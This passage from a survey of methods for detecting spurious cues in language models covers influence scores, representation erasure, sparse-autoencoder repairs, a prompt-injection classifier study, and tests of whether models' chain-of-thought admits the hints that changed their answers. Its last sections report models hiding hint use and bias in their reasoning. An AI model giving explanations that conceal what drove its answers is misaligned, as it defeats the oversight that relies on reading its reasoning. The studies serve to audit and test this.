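A person has to infer the cue from what the influential examples have in common. For example, BERT correctly labelled the HANS premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" as entailing the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pair that most supported this prediction was a sentence about having fun and an exact copy of it. The other influential pairs also had nothing to do with managers, but in all of them the hypothesis repeated much of the premise.

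Han and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. If a cue affects a prediction, it should be common among both the most supportive and the most opposing training examples, and less common among those with scores near zero. They therefore fitted a curve to the training examples for each test input:

overlap ≈ a · (influence)² + b · (influence) + c

A positive *a* means that overlap rises towards both extremes. The average *a* was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailment. The average was 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, which the researchers take to mean that BERT relies less on overlap in natural text.

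When "not" was added to the hypothesis in HANS pairs whose correct label is entailment, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The influential training examples evidently change with the cues in the test input.

It is less clear that this measures reliance on a bad cue. Training pairs that resemble a test pair often have high influence on it, and every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap may be influential because of that resemblance. A model that understood passives perfectly might also have learned them from pairs that use the same words in a different order. The coefficients are nearly identical for the two predicted labels, which fits this reading at least as well as the researchers' view that BERT recognised the overlap even when it didn't answer "entailment". Han and colleagues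 do say that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) proposes reducing the guesswork by scoring the features inside the influential training examples. In the restaurant case, a developer would see "ambiance" highlighted in the most influential training reviews instead of having to spot it. Koh and Liang had already derived a version of this method, which estimates how a prediction would change if one feature of one training example changed slightly. Using it on the hospital data, they found that the feature marking patients as children contributed much of the four children's influence. The combined method depends on both parts, however, so a poor way of scoring words can make the results unreliable even when the list of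 examples is good.

### Unlearning a known cue

If influence scores can show that a model depends on a cue, training could push them towards a pattern in which it doesn't. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, do this with a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian and takes the cosine similarity between two gradients:

influence(z, t) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(t)‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents a few outliers with very large gradients from appearing influential for every prediction, a problem Barshan and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

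One of their tasks was to tell short sentences from long ones. The researchers put the word "Negative" before 90 per cent of the short training sentences and "Positive" before 90 per cent of the long ones, and swapped the words in the rest. In the test set, the words were unrelated to length. A model that judges only length should learn about a long sentence equally from long sentences with either word. In an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, training sentences with the same word had more influence. Influence tuning adds a penalty for this:

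J = (average influence of examples with the same cue − average influence of examples with a different cue)²

Both averages cover only examples with the same label as the sentence in question. Training alternates between reducing the ordinary loss and reducing J.

The other task was to detect whether a sentence's main verb ends in "-ing". The cue was the order of "the" and "a", which predicted the label 99.7 per cent of the time in training and 66.7 per cent in the test. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The baseline, adversarial training, trains the model so that a second classifier can't recover the cue from the model's internal representation.

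| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Influence tuning, output weights only | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary, with the cue removed from the data | 85.0% | not tested |

Both versions of influence tuning beat the baseline, and the version restricted to output weights did about as well as the full method. Han and Tsvetkov show that for two examples with the same label, the restricted version's influence score is just the cosine similarity between BERT's final representations of the two texts. This version therefore trains the model to represent texts alike whether or not they share the cue. The gain may not come from tracing predictions to training examples.

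Influence tuning also requires someone to name the cue and mark which examples have it. The researchers report that marking 5 to 20 per cent of the examples was enough to beat the baselines, but on the verb task the full method scored 81.7 per cent with 5 per cent marked and 80.5 per cent with 10 per cent marked, both below adversarial training with all the examples marked. These scores are averages that leave out runs in which the model failed to learn even its training set, up to two in five.

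### Language models and their pretraining text

Tracing a large language model's output in this way requires a gradient for every text in its enormous training set. Researchers reduce the computation by compressing the gradients, replacing the Hessian with a cruder approximation and scoring only a sample of the texts. Each shortcut could introduce errors, and checking for them by retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that this check alone took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

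Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test on models small enough to train from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that had this property from the training text. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second didn't. The removed sentences must have contributed to those correct answers, so a good tracing method should rank such sentences highly.

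For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The share reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", which are correct with some quantifiers but not with "all". It reached 51 per cent for word order in questions and for words like "anymore", which need a negation, but only 30 per cent for reflexives like "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100 per cent on reflexives and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on quantifiers and words like "anymore".

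These figures come from a favourable setting, because the researchers had both a correct and an incorrect version of each test sentence. They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect version. A developer who wants to explain an ordinary output has no such pair, and for reflexives and negation, ranking by influence on the correct version alone was not enough.

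The remaining sentences in the top ten were often related to the property. For "the boy hurt himself", they might include a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but could still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". A model can learn a rule from indirect evidence, so this is a fair defence of the method. But it also makes the method hard to prove wrong, because almost any English sentence shares some construction with the test sentence.

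Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Earlier studies of larger models also found facts hard to trace. As Sindlinger and colleagues recount, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found a document supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that keyword search was better than their influence method at retrieving texts that state the fact.

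However, a text that states a fact didn't necessarily cause the model to learn it. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text correctly predicted about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported. After the researchers removed the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, and many that mention only one, the retrained model missed 261 of these but still predicted about 60 per cent correctly. Some supporting sentences probably slipped through the filter. The model may also have predicted some answers from general patterns, for example by favouring a frequently mentioned city.

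Other researchers study how a statistic of the whole training text, such as how often two names occur together, affects a model's answers. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer questions more accurately when the names involved often co-occur in the training text. Famous facts could be easier for other reasons, so Elazar, Kassner, Ravfogel and colleagues estimated the causal effect of such statistics on models' factual predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues credit them with establishing the link. In later experiments, removing or anonymising names before training also made models learn fewer facts. This approach suits secondary signals well because a cue like "ambiance" usually gets its effect from hundreds of reviews rather than any single one.

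### How fragile the scores are

Influence scores have drawn several objections besides the amount of computation they require. Basu and colleagues (2021) argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Bae and colleagues (2022) showed that damping and similar repairs change what the score estimates, so that it no longer matches the effect of leaving an example out and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) questioned whether that effect is the right target, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one example.

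The effect of a group of examples is easier to measure than the effect of a single one, because removing 1,000 examples makes a difference large enough to detect. But adding up individual scores can miss effects that appear only when many similar examples are removed together. If 500 reviews all support the same association with "ambiance", removing any one of them changes little, and every one may get a low score.

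Fixes can also cause new problems. Like Han and Tsvetkov, Sindlinger and colleagues normalised the gradients to keep outliers from dominating. After that, 22 per cent of the Wikipedia model's top results for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

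Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC, the most elaborate of their three Hessian approximations, was the most consistent, while ignoring the Hessian worked worst. They trained each model only once, so they can't say how much these results depend on chance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out a further risk, that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

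### Changing the data of a reward model

The most ambitious recent use of these ideas is to change the training data and retrain the model. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) did this with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score the responses of other language models. The reward model was based on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and tended to favour long and heavily formatted responses.

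RM-Bench measures how much a model relies on style when it judges pairs of responses. In the Easy pairs, the better response is also longer or more formatted. In the Normal pairs, the styles match, and in the Hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

Instead of inverting a Hessian, Wang and colleagues made many slightly different versions of the trained model by adding noise to its weights while keeping them close to their trained values. For each version, they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on the benchmark. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair z is

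χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on that pair and L is the average training loss. If versions that do unusually well on z also do well on the Hard pairs, χ is negative, and giving z more weight should lower the Hard loss. The researchers computed this for 74,508 training pairs. They then solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on the others, and trained a new model on the reweighted data. In a second version, they set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

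| Accuracy | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0. Some of that fall was intended, because the original model got many Easy pairs right by relying on style. But accuracy on Normal pairs, where style doesn't help, didn't improve, so the new model relies less on style but is no better at judging content. The changes also varied widely by type of prompt. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose by 36 points and the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, while on programming prompts almost nothing changed.

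The three-target version also reduced Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, where the right response is to answer. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal, since a correction against length would tend to discount them. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27 compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. This is stronger evidence than a list of influential examples, because the researchers changed the weights of the suspected pairs and observed the effect. However, their own reweighting had caused the fault, which made its source easier to find than that of a fault in an ordinary model.

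The theory describes very small changes in the weights, but the researchers made larger ones. These changes gave negative weights to 5.3 per cent of the pairs with three targets and 18.1 per cent with fifteen. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so the model learned the opposite of what people had chosen. They acknowledge that the theory provides only a direction, and that its success with changes this large is an empirical finding. They also used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the result. RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, is only a partial check because they consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on it fell in both versions.

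Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, not counting the retraining. The weights can be reused for other models, which would spread that computing time across them. With the three-target weights from the 9-billion-parameter model, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 on the 27-billion version. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

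## Evidence from the model's internal representations

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns the words of a review into a predicted label. If the model relies on whether a review mentions the ambiance, its activations must encode this in some form. Researchers can therefore search the activations for such cues, including ones that may not depend on any single word, such as the writer's gender.

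### What a probe can establish

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. To build a probe for "ambiance", a researcher runs a few thousand reviews through the model and saves the activations h for each. Without changing the model, the researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive when the review mentions the ambiance and negative when it doesn't. If the probe does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review mentions the ambiance.

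A model may not use a property even when a probe can detect it in the model's internal representations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes beat chance even on properties that were meaningless noise. It also cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

Elazar and colleagues remove a property from the model's activations and check whether the model's output changes. This is like a counterfactual edit, but it doesn't require writing a fluent review that lacks only that property.

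### Removing a direction

To remove a property, they use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). Given a probe with weights w, it replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives h′. The product w · h′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives every text the same answer.

If a model has only two activations and the "ambiance" probe has weights w = (3, 4), a review with activations (2, 1) gets a probe score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Since w · w = 3² + 4² = 25, the projection subtracts 10/25 of (3, 4) from the activations. This leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a probe score of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0.

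The effect of removing the direction that the probe found depends on the weights of the model's output layer. If they are (1, 1), the review's score falls from 3 to 0.2, so the model was using that direction. If they are (4, −3), the score stays at 5. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, even though only the first model relies on what it detects.

One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may still detect the property along another direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, projects again, and repeats until probes do no better than guessing the most common answer. In the two-number example, a second projection would reduce every review to (0, 0).

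Later methods remove less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects once, along the difference between the average activations of the two groups. In tests on gender in word representations, this protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the covariance between the activations and the property zero:

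h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) puts all directions on the same scale, P picks out the direction associated with the property, and Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale. For a yes-or-no property, the edit removes at most one direction and gives examples with and without the property the same average activation.

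### What BERT uses to predict words

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the final representations from which BERT predicts words. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had, since any large edit could do damage. BERT's accuracy before the edits was high, at 94 per cent, because its input included the words it had to predict.

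| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
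| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, so finding no effect at one layer doesn't rule out use at another. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

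The evidence on parts of speech is good, because removing that information did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the support for this is weaker. Removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation did almost as much damage as removing the information about grammatical relations.

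In another check, they gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least its original level for four of the six properties, but only to 92.7 per cent for detailed parts of speech and 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations. For these two properties, INLP had evidently removed other useful information as well.

### When the cue and the task overlap

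Such side effects are a serious problem for secondary signals because a cue that predicts the label tends to share directions with it. In the thousand restaurant reviews, for example, the difference in average activations between reviews that mention the ambiance and reviews that don't is largely the difference between praise and complaint, so removing it makes praise and complaint harder to tell apart. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase sentiment words that UNMASK had flagged as cues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell by 20 points.

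SPLINCE is designed to avoid this damage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as removing the covariance between the activations and the cue while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. It cannot do both if the cue and the label coincide in every training example, because the two covariances are then the same.

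A later layer may also be able to recover an erased cue by combining activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between erasing a property across all texts and erasing it among texts with the same label. For example, mentioning the ambiance might raise an activation in favourable reviews and lower it by the same amount in unfavourable ones. If the four combinations of ambiance and opinion are equally common, the average activation is the same whether or not a review mentions the ambiance. LEACE then changes nothing, but a later layer could still combine this activation with the opinion to recover the cue. To remove cues that linear probes miss, *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses small neural networks as probes and projects along their gradients. This erases cues more thoroughly, but it doesn't separate a cue from a label correlated with it.

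### Restaurant reviews with known effects

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, tested explanation methods against the known effects of concepts in real reviews. To measure these effects, they had crowd workers edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing only what each one conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might turn praise for the decor into a complaint or leave the decor out. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall star rating, and the majority label matched the intended change in 99 per cent of edits.

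For a classifier N, which gives a score to each of the five star ratings, the true effect of an edit is

N(edited review) − N(original review)

An explanation method has to estimate this difference without access to the edited review. Abraham and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the true difference in direction, size, and both together. These are the errors for BERT.

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
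|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a real review that has the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Predict BERT's output from the aspect labels (S-Learner) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average difference between groups of reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

None of the methods in the table looks inside BERT. The comparison with a real review, meant as a simple baseline, beat most of the published methods. TCAV, which uses a concept's direction in the activations, had a direction error of 1.00, the same as guessing. Comparing TCAV with the methods in the table is somewhat unfair, because all of them except guessing used information about whether an aspect was changing from bad to good or from good to bad, which TCAV lacked. INLP also lacked this information, but it tied for the best result on direction. Looking inside the model can therefore help, although INLP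 can estimate only the effect of removing an aspect, not of reversing it.

Editing reviews to change the ambiance from bad to good raised the human ratings by 0.93 stars on average, but it raised BERT's predicted ratings by 1.27. For food, the increases were 1.84 and 1.90. BERT's effect for ambiance is more than a third larger than the human one, although Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's effects well aligned with the human ones. Perhaps BERT uses good ambiance as a sign that everything else was good too, as it often would be in ordinary reviews.

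All these methods need someone to name the concept in advance. Other methods search the activations for concepts automatically, but the concepts they find may have little effect on the output. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier such method on a BERT classifier for film reviews. On average, removing one of its concepts changed the share of original predictions that could be reproduced by only 0.06 percentage points. The paper's own method, which rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction, raised this to 9.47 points. A larger change is expected, since the method is trained to produce one. The changes also occur in BERT activations reconstructed by a small added network, so some of the effect may come from that network.

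### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of many features, with the aim that each will have one recognisable meaning:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. The constant b is the same for all texts, and ε is the part that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises both a large ε and a large sum of strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given text. To label a feature, a person reads the passages in which it is strongest and looks at which words it makes more likely.

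In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier with a method they call SHIFT. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict a person's profession from a short biography. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They then inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. After switching those 55 off, they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In an optional last step, they retrained it on the original biased data with the 55 features still off.

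| Classifier | Correct profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. It did this with labelled training data that contained no male nurses or female professors. LEACE couldn't have done so with the same data, because erasing gender would also have erased profession.

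This result depended on using features. When the researchers switched off 55 individual neurons instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5 per cent, even though they used the balanced data to choose the neurons. Switching off the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender gave 62.9 per cent, which is lower than when the researchers chose the features by their own judgement.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because they had built the gender cue into the data themselves and knew about it when they judged the features. Gender is also easy to recognise from a list of words and passages, and a subtler cue might not be.

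The features may not capture everything the classifier uses. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error ε accounts for 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis of a biography classifier with a general autoencoder and a specialised one, and in both cases part of the error still affected the classifier's output.

### Detecting the threat or the dataset

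Companies use classifiers to flag malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined whether such classifiers depend on signs of which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, just under half of them malicious. He trained a logistic regression classifier on a language model's activations at the end of each prompt. The classifier is a probe, and its weights show which activations it uses.

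Many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can predict the label by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal whether it does this, because prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Fomin therefore also trained the classifier on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

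| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Datasets with only one label don't fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. However, even a classifier that doesn't rely on secondary signals might do worse on a new dataset because its threats are of unfamiliar kinds.

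To identify the features responsible, Fomin trained the classifier on sparse autoencoder features and compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a weight of 2 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, the feature's retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These shortcuts made up 28 per cent of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 44 per cent for Gemma. The figure for Llama falls to 14 per cent with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56 per cent with 0.7. The measure may also flag relevant features. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of threat, a feature that detects it will lose weight when that dataset is missing.

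Switching off the 14 shortcut features for Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. On Gemma, switching off 22 features raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. So despite SHIFT's success, switching off suspicious features may not help when a cue is spread over many features.

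The features also have weaknesses. Fomin cites Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), who found that inspecting features one at a time can lead to wrong labels because features interact. He also cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ones built on the original activations in 98 per cent of settings across 113 tasks. Fomin found the same for Llama, where the features reached an AUC of 0.838 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the original activations. But on Gemma the features did better, with 76.2 per cent accuracy against 68.3.

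Removing whole directions instead of single features had mixed results. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify a prompt's dataset and projected them out. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. Some of the directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify malicious prompts.

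## The model's own written explanations

A language model can also generate a plain-English explanation of its answer. Getting one takes seconds and requires no access to the model's activations. The explanation might mention a cue that nobody suspected, or one that highlights can't show, such as the overlap between two sentences. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch bad decisions by reading it.

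A model's written explanation is useful for auditing only if it reports what determined the answer. Models learn to write explanations from people, who explain why an answer is right, not how a neural network reached it. A model can therefore give a good argument for an answer it reached by a shortcut.

### Learning to explain from examples

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds explanations to the 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the important words and explained the label. One explanation was that an adult holding a stick can't be walking away empty-handed, because holding a stick means using one's hands.

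The researchers then repeated the hypothesis-only test. A model that saw only the hypothesis labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. A similar model, trained to write the explanation instead, scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete answers. The lower score makes sense because the word "nobody" in a hypothesis suggests a contradiction but doesn't reveal what in the premise the hypothesis contradicts.

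Part of the gap exists because explanations are harder to write than labels. When a model saw both sentences, it labelled 80 of the same 100 pairs correctly but wrote correct explanations for only about 28 of those 80 (35 per cent). The fairer comparison is therefore between 7 correct explanations without the premise and about 28 with it.

Camburu (2020) concludes in her thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that a model is more reliable if it can explain its labels correctly as well as get them right. That may hold on average, but it doesn't show that any particular label depended on the reason given. The model that saw both sentences chose a label first, and a separate component then wrote an explanation. The classifier could have chosen "contradiction" because of the word "nobody", while the other component found the real conflict with the premise. Camburu distinguishes a correct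 explanation, which gives a sound argument for the label, from a faithful one, and leaves open whether these explanations are faithful.

Another experiment reversed the order, with one network writing the explanation and a second predicting the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.7 per cent, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64 per cent. The label now depends on the explanation, but a cue could still affect which explanation the first network writes. The label can be predicted from the explanation's wording alone 97 per cent of the time, so if the word "nobody" leads the first network to start a typical "contradiction" explanation, the label is practically settled.

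### Cues placed in the prompt

To test whether explanations are faithful, experimenters can add a cue to the prompt, much as others planted signals in classifiers' training data. They ask a question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

admission rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

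Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. Their cues included a remark suggesting an answer and worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers on reasoning problems, and the models' written reasoning supported the new answers without mentioning the cues.

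*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test with models trained to reason at length before answering, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 per cent. These rates leave out answers that stayed the same, so they don't show how often the hints worked. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models in a way that made them exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

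Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Depending on the model, an average of 20 to 45 per cent of runs switched to the hinted answer. Young used two methods to measure how often the models admitted using the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as an admission and sent the rest to three other models.

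| Hint | Switches | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

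When the hint was the professor's opinion, the same responses gave an admission rate of 54 or 97 per cent, depending on what counted as an admission. With Claude as the judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of admission. An admission rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

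Some switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth hint only reordered the choices so that the target came first, and it produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also due to chance, and the reasoning in all of those omitted the hint, the admission rate for switches that a hint caused would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5.

A model may also mention a wrong hint because the hint conflicts with its own working. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Secondary signals usually point to the right answer, at least on data like the training data, so tests with wrong hints may overstate how often models mention such signals when they rely on them.

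Most users see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither mentioned it. Young describes a similar gap as systematic suppression. But his prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

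### Associations learned in training

A model can quote a hint because the hint is in the prompt. It learns the link between "ambiance" and praise from many training reviews, and nothing in the prompt states that link. A model that always reported hints might therefore still fail to report such a link.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

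They then tested three models on 30 questions adapted from *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark for social bias. Turpin and colleagues had added weak evidence to these questions that a model could use to justify a biased choice. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and change or remove them one at a time. For each concept, they measured how far the distribution of answers moved:

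effect = average over edits of Σ P(y | edited) log [P(y | edited) / P(y | original)], summed over the answers y

They compared this effect with how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered. In one question, a low-income man asks for help with measurements at a bake sale while a rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
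|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Which of them was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered that the question can't be decided, and gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently made them more cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations didn't include this. The influence of a factor missing from a model's explanation can therefore reflect a safeguard as well as a prejudice.

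Matton and colleagues summarise faithfulness as the correlation between effects and citations. The correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the models. A model can also score high while omitting something important, as GPT-3.5 did on the bake-sale question, where it scored 0.72 but hardly ever cited wealth.

### Searching for unmentioned factors

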